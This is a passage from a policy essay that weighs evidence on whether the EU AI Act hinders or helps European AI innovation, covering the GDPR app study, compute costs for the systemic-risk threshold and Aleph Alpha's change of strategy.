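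Interviews are a good way to find out which paragraphs of the Act confuse people, but they can't show whether it reduced the number of start-ups or new products. Fifteen people are too few to represent European business, and those who agree to an hour-long interview about a law probably care about it more than most. Above all, the study has no comparison group. If an interviewee says the Act delayed a product by six months, nobody can observe how long the same product would have taken without it.

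Economists have attempted such a comparison for the EU's data protection law, the GDPR. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler, Kummer and colleagues, 2022) found that about a third of the apps in Google's Play store disappeared because of the law and that launches of new ones fell by half. The GDPR covers almost every app that handles personal data, while the AI Act leaves most AI systems nearly untouched, so these figures don't apply to it. Still, they make the critics' fear hard to dismiss as lobbying.

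Evidence that the Act helps innovation is no better. Plattform Lernende Systeme, a German expert network, lists "KI made in Europe" as a possible competitive advantage but also warns that the law may hold innovation back. The supposed advantage is that customers will pay for AI they can trust. But the Act applies to everyone who sells in the EU, so an American model sold there has to meet the same requirements as a French one. Compliance could distinguish European suppliers only outside the EU, and only if customers there cared about EU rules.

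A more convincing benefit is the information that model providers now have to give their customers. A company with twenty employees that builds a hiring tool on another company's model no longer has to bargain for a description of the model's limits. This should save it some testing, though how much depends on how candid the providers are.

### Capital and computing power

Europe was behind in large models before the Act could have had much effect. In *Schriftliche Stellungnahme*, from May 2023, Andrulis was answering a question in which the Bundestag's digital committee put the American share of large foundation models at nearly three quarters and the Chinese share at another 15 percent. The Act entered into force more than a year later. The Commission's 2021 draft was about applications, so it is unlikely to have scared many investors away from models before 2023. Other European laws may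 have done so, but changing the AI Act wouldn't fix that.

By a rough calculation, a competitor needs about 20 million dollars of computing to train a model that reaches the Act's threshold for systemic risk, assuming a single successful run and excluding failed experiments, data and salaries. In training, an Nvidia H100, the leading AI chip of 2023, performs around 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second. One chip would need about 7 million hours to reach the threshold, and ten thousand chips would need about a month, at three dollars per chip per hour. If the additional duties for systemic risk cost another two million, any finance director would object to the ten percent surcharge, but a company that can't raise the 20 million wouldn't have to pay it because its model wouldn't reach the threshold.

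Aleph Alpha announced a financing round of more than 500 million dollars from a group of large industrial companies in November 2023, the month of the non-paper, while the rules were still in dispute. The prospect of regulation evidently didn't deter those backers, although it may have deterred others. Even with the money, the company stopped competing to build the largest models. In September 2024 Andrulis told Bloomberg that a European language model was no longer sufficient as a business model and didn't justify the investment. Aleph Alpha turned to software that helps companies and public agencies use AI. The reason he gave was commercial, and the duties for GPAI models would not apply for another eleven months.

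Csernatoni concludes that Europe should invest more and build its own digital infrastructure if it wants technological sovereignty. Her argument is stronger for model makers than for companies that apply AI. A start-up selling hiring software doesn't need ten thousand chips, but the cost of a conformity assessment may well determine whether its product is worth launching.
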